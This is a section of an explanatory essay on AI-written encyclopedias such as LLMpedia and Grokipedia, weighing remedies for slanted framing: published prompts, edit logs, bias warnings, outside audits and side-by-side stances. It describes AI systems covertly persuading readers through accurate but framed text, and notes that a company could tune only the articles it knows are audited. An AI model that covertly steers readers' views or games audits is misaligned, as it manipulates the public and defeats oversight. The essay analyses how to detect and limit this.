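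### Cheap to write, expensive to judge

Paid model access for LLMpedia cost about $3,500 in total for about a million GPT-5-mini articles, or roughly a third of a cent each. A campaign group could easily afford an encyclopedia written from its own stance. Finding readers would be harder, judging by Grokipedia's traffic despite Musk's promotion, but the encyclopedia could still reach people through AI systems that cite it.

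Fact-checking alone would not catch its lean. The framed summaries that moved readers' opinions were accurate, and LLMpedia's precision hardly changed with the persona.

People can judge framing, but paying them to do it costs far more per article than generating the text. Having raters compare 200 pairs of articles would cost about $3,100, nearly as much as generating LLMpedia's million articles. Any remedy that depends on people reading every article is therefore unrealistic.

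### Publishing the instructions and the edit log

The easiest remedy is for an encyclopedia to publish the instructions its model follows at every stage. Readers could then see any instruction to distrust the mainstream press. Saeed and Razniewski publish these instructions for LLMpedia. Many LLMpedia pages also show how many of the article's links entered the queue for new articles. For the page about the Association for Computational Linguistics, it was 4 of 129.

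Published instructions would not reveal a lean that comes from the training data or the search results. Outsiders would also have to trust that the company uses the instructions it publishes, though they could check by running the same model with those instructions and comparing the articles.

A public edit log helps with changes made after the first draft, as it did with Grok's false suggestion about Musk and the Epstein files. But the log has to be reliable, and Grokipedia's is not. A better one would keep every past version of an article and never alter old entries, as Wikipedia's edit histories do.

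A log also doesn't correct errors by itself. Grokipedia approved or implemented 76.5 percent of factual corrections before its editing freeze, according to DiResta and Robertson. During the freeze, people with errors in their biographies had nobody to appeal to. Those errors harm them whether or not the article changes anyone's politics, and a human contact would help them more than a complete log.

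### Warning readers

An encyclopedia could also tell readers which way it leans. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested such warnings on Americans who were about to talk to a chatbot. Some read that skewed training data might make the chatbot favour progressive or conservative views, and others also read about the political donations of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The chatbot was less persuasive when people believed it was biased.

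A label that only identifies a text as AI-written seems to do less. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read a one-sided or two-sided article about basic income, with or without such a label. The label made the article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

Warnings can make people distrust a fair text as easily as a slanted one. A warning about Grokipedia or Wikipedia would need good evidence of the lean it describes, and the two sites' supporters would dispute the baseline for measuring it.

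### Outside audits

When a company won't disclose its process, audits are the most promising remedy because they need only the published text. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same prompts repeatedly and watch for changes. They add that a broad push to the left or right would be easier to detect than a push on one issue, since it would affect answers on many subjects.

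Encyclopedias are easier to audit than chatbots, whose answers can differ from one user to the next. Koch and Posztos compared the same politicians' biographies in February and November 2026 and published their materials, so other researchers can rerun the comparison. A regular audit could use a fixed list of subjects and keep some of them secret, so that a company couldn't improve only the articles being checked. Software could score all the articles cheaply, and people could read a small random sample.

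An audit can show that an encyclopedia has shifted politically, or that it treats two parties differently than Wikipedia does. It can't determine which position is neutral or force a company to change anything. Its results would probably affect AI companies most, because they can decide how often their systems cite a source.

### Several stances side by side

Another approach is to show several articles on a topic, each from a different point of view, instead of a single neutral one. LLMpedia's website already does this for research. It puts the three personas' articles in adjacent columns and highlights the words from the framing lists, which makes it much easier to notice what one version leaves out. Sanger's proposed competing articles, written from declared points of view, would do something similar for Wikipedia.

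The main objection is that equal columns can give a fringe view equal standing. If an article on vaccines and autism had one column for the scientific evidence and another for the claims of discredited authors, readers might conclude that scientists are evenly divided. A warning above the second column would help only the readers who read it.

An encyclopedia could reduce this problem by giving every version the same checked facts and letting the versions differ only on values and emphasis. On abortion, for example, all of them would give the same figures and laws, but each would present its own moral argument. Someone would still have to decide which questions are factual and which views get their own version. Wikipedia's editors already make a similar decision about how much weight to give each view, and their critics would probably object to it here too.

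Readers may also open only the version they already agree with. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, the liberal summary moved liberals further left and the conservative summary moved conservatives further right. If people chose versions that way, an encyclopedia with several stances could push them further apart than a single imperfect article would.
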